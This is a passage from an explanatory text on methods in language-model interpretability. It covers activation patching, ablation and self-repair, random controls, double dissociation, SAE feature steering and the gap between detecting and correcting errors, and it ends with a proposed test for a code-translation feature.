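Copying a trained direction often seems to have a larger effect than copying the whole state. In six small models, researchers trained directions to make the model give another prompt's answer, mostly in tasks on grammar, facts and sentiment. Copying the direction had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one case, copying the whole state produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while copying the direction produced 86%. At 4,300 places, copying the direction had an effect and copying the whole state had no detectable one, though most of these effects were small. When the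 researchers instead trained the directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the extra effect disappeared.

It is therefore useful to compare the effect of any trained direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. If the direction has a much larger effect, that is a warning sign. Cleaned task vectors may be another example, since they often worked better than the originals. Simple averages seem safer. In most of the tasks, the difference between the average states of two classes had 88% of the effect of the whole state.

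### What an ablation can hide

The backup heads mentioned earlier can cause the opposite problem by hiding the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes whole attention layers compensating for one another after an ablation, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that compensation for single ablated heads is common but incomplete in several model families.

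It is natural to imagine a spare part switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units were active all along and were working *against* the part that the researcher removed. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect. They varied the signal from these neurons and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer:

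contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A unit with b = 1 and γ = −3 normally contributes −2, so it opposes the right answer, but it contributes +1 when the signal is neutral. In an ablation study, this 3-point rise would look like backup, although the unit follows the same rule throughout. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers chose units that favour or suppress words like "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold elsewhere in the models.

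Zero is often a poor value for ablation because it may be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 when the target language is Python and 4 when it is Rust, so the neutral value is 5. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it five times as far from neutral as its normal Rust value. The model then receives an extreme Rust signal, when the researcher meant to remove the signal.

Features can also be redundant, so that removing any one of them does little. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three such features in Qwen3-1.7B, related to philosophy, statements about being an AI, and wonder. Subtracting any one left recipes and car instructions intact, but subtracting all three sometimes produced a recipe with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content.

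### Random controls and double dissociation

Removing many units at once has a different drawback, which is that it can damage everything the model does. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), language scores fell as the researchers removed more units, even when they chose the units at random. Removing targeted units lowered the scores more, but the researchers needed the random removals to tell how much of the drop was specific to the targeted units.

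A size-matched random control removes the same number of randomly chosen units, preferably several times and from the same layers. Wilam's neurons for Python's `break` failed such a test. When the intervention adds or subtracts a direction, the control should use a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this control and found the meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs when they subtracted their three features, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. They also subtracted five other sets of three features and found no such codes in 360 outputs. Those sets often damaged the text in other ways, though, so the result of the comparison depends on what kind of damage a researcher counts.

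If removing chosen units harms a model more than removing random ones, the chosen units matter more, but the comparison doesn't show what they are for. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), deleting a targeted set of attention weights in Gemma 3 1B reduced the average length of its answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while deleting equally many random weights left it at 27.3. The model with the targeted deletion would also fail at translating code, but that failure wouldn't show that the deleted weights are specific to translation.

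A double dissociation deals with this by using two abilities and two sets of units. As *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines it, removing set A has to impair one task selectively, while removing set B selectively impairs the other. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Translating code | Summarising code |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 80% |
| Without set A | 35% | 76% |
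| Without set B | 77% | 38% |

The first two rows alone could mean that translation is more fragile, so that any damage affects it first. The third row rules this out, because summarising is impaired more there.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) provides the closest example for in-context learning. It separates heads that recognise which labels are allowed from heads that learn which label belongs to which input. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that used an allowed label from nearly 100% to about 20%. The researchers then scrambled the letters in the demonstrations, which left the model little to learn from. Removing the recognition heads still had an effect, but removing the learning heads had almost none. When the researchers changed the labels in the demonstrations instead, the pattern reversed, and removing the recognition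 heads had much less effect.

Even a clean dissociation applies only to the tasks tested. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal produces a particular type of language impairment. Removing the heads that met this test on a task about Cinderella rarely produced the same impairment on a task about a sandwich.

### When a feature fires and what it causes

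Researchers usually check an SAE feature's label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested several. One Qwen feature fired on passages like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each:

| Amount of the feature added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
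|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At a steering strength of +500, the model stopped giving disclaimers and began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Adding more of a disclaimer feature should not have this effect. But much of the text was repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

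A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Its label also mentioned disclaimers, and subtracting the feature reduced the share of answers containing them from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But the share of answers in which the model wrote as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which could not be predicted from the label. Of these answers, 89% passed the same check. The researchers found no further clear case among 47 other Qwen features, partly because steering strong enough to change the text's style had already degraded the text, so it is hard to say how common such mismatches are.

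Researchers need to test a feature labelled "translate code" by strengthening it, because a feature that fires on translations may make the model do something else, such as add comments that explain the code.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

If a model represents whether its code is correct, changing that representation might fix the code. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tried this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 short Python problems. They used one SAE feature to predict errors and another to correct them.

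The error detector had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of errors that set off an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.703 × 0.985 / 1.688 ≈ 0.82

Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable, but the model failed about 70% of the problems, so a detector that always predicted an error would also have an F1 of 0.82, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1. A fairer measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct solution. It was only about 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5.

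Adding the other feature corrected 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would repair about 28 solutions and break about 44. But when the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write this feature's direction, 83.6% of the correct solutions broke, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The model then often produced only comments or nothing. It seems to need the direction to write any code, so the ablation doesn't show that the feature represents correctness.

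*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a signal of correctness transfers between programming languages. The researchers traced how features in Gemma 2 2B contribute to each line of code and trained a classifier on the resulting graphs. Within one language, its AUROC was 80% for Python, 72% for C++ and 68% for Java. When trained on one language and tested on another, it reached only 53 to 62%, while the model's own confidence in its tokens gave 51 to 56%. Suppressing one feature in a binary search example also changed a faulty `high = mid` into the correct `high = mid - 1`, but this is a single case.

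The gap between detection and correction seems even larger in a medical study. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45%, while a simple classifier trained on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers then tried to turn this internal signal into better answers:

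| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raising 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching one layer, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a "detected minus missed" vector, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

A fourth method, tested on a different model, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Changing random concepts in that model corrected 26 of the misses and lost 29 of the detections.

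However, the gap is probably smaller than it looks. With a better method for reading its answers, the model's detection rate was 73% before any intervention. The classifier also had an unintended clue, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished these two kinds of text would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The SAE, trained on just these 400 cases, had around 1,455 active features per token, so changing 20 of them may have been too little. Still, none of the methods corrected more than a quarter of Qwen's missed hazards, so a property that can be read from a model's activations can't necessarily be used to change its answer.

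### Testing on new inputs and in new domains

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether function vectors and task vectors built from ten demonstrations work on sentences with new combinations of words. The tasks were to find the negation, such as "not", and to find the words it applies to, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often".

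With the best vectors, GPT-J found the negation about 90% of the time and Qwen3 4B about 80%. Accuracy at finding the negation's scope was between 0 and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format. Both results cover only sentences that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations, so the low scores can't be due to sentences that were too hard for it. The demonstrations must give the model something that the vector doesn't contain.

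The high scores are weak evidence of a general ability, because a simple baseline found the negation in 65% of all sentences, while the models with demonstrations found it in 62% and 64%. A vector could pass this test by carrying a shortcut. A test of generality therefore needs inputs on which shortcuts fail, and ideally new formats as well as new sentences.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, set a stricter test in Qwen2.5 7B. The model worked with the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and four-digit binary strings, and had to give the next, previous or mirror-image item. Shan asked whether the change from "next" to "previous" is the same for numbers as for letters. For each number x, the change is

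Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x)

where h is the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Shan added Δ(3) to a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the change carries the operation, the model should move from "j" towards "h". The number 3 corresponds to "d", not "i", so a vector that simply contained the answer for 3 would push the model towards the wrong letter.

Shan tested 36 candidates, formed by combining two wordings, three pairs of domains and six changes of operation. Shan fixed the candidates and the criteria for success in advance, then ran the test on two separate sets of inputs. Five candidates passed on the first set, and someone who had stopped there could have reported five successes. Three passed on the second set. The only candidate that passed on both was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in one of the two wordings.

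For this candidate, adding the vector produced 55% of the shift that a real "previous" prompt would have caused. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3%, but vectors for the *wrong* operation produced 29%. So about half of the effect wasn't specific to the operation, and a comparison with random vectors alone would not have shown this. The result covers only one model, and the same change passed the test on only one of the two sets that used the other wording.

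### A test for code translation

A researcher can use the same safeguards when testing a candidate feature for translating code. The researcher would need several hundred unpublished programs in Java and C, each with tests. With 400 programs, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a drop of 20 points would be easy to detect.

1. **Find a candidate on Java to Python.** Compare prompts that contain four matching pairs with prompts in which the Python lines don't match the Java. Both contain the same languages in the same layout. Choose a feature that is more active with matching pairs and whose removal damages the translation, then confirm it on Java programs that played no part in the search.
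2. **Fix the details.** Write down the feature, the layer, the strength of each intervention and the criteria for success before testing anything else.
3. **Remove it elsewhere.** Lower the feature to its average in the prompts with unrelated lines, not to zero. Do this for C to Rust, with demonstrations and with a written instruction, and for two control tasks: summarising C code in English and writing new Rust from a description. As a random control, change 50 other features of similar activity by the same amount.
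4. **Add it elsewhere.** Give the model a C program without a request, and add a vector that makes it write Rust. Check whether also adding the candidate turns unrelated Rust into a program that passes the C program's tests. Copy the whole state from a real translation prompt for comparison.

The control tasks matter because translating C to Rust also involves reading C and writing Rust. Summarising a C program requires understanding it, and writing a new Rust program requires knowing Rust syntax, but neither requires translating between programming languages. The researcher could score the summaries by whether they correctly answer fixed questions about what each program does.

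Suppose the intact model succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and 77% of the time after random changes. These invented success rates show what removing four different kinds of feature might do:

| Task | General translation | Java to Python only | Inferring a task from examples | Code in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python, examples | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| C to Rust, examples | 40% | 77% | 38% | 36% |
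| C to Rust, instruction | 42% | 77% | 76% | 37% |
| Summarising C | 76% | 77% | 77% | 40% |
| Writing new Rust | 75% | 77% | 77% | 36% |

All four features look identical on the prompts where the researcher found them. Removing a general translation feature would impair C to Rust translation with both kinds of prompt and leave the control tasks near 77%. Adding it should also produce working Rust versions of C programs, without greatly exceeding the effect of the whole state. To establish a double dissociation, the researcher would then find features for summarising and show that removing them harms summaries more than translations.

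If removing and adding the feature both have the expected effects on Java to Python translation but have no more effect than random changes on C to Rust, the feature isn't general. It would also refute the claim if removing the feature damaged the control tasks equally, because the feature would then support coding tasks in general. If removing it lowered performance when the prompt gives examples but not when it gives instructions, that would suggest the feature only helps the model infer the task.

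If adding the feature works on C to Rust but removing it has no effect, the result is inconclusive. Another feature may have the same effect, so the researcher should remove similar features along with it before deciding. A clear failure would refute the claim for this feature, but the model could still have a general mechanism for translation, since another dictionary could divide the same activations differently.
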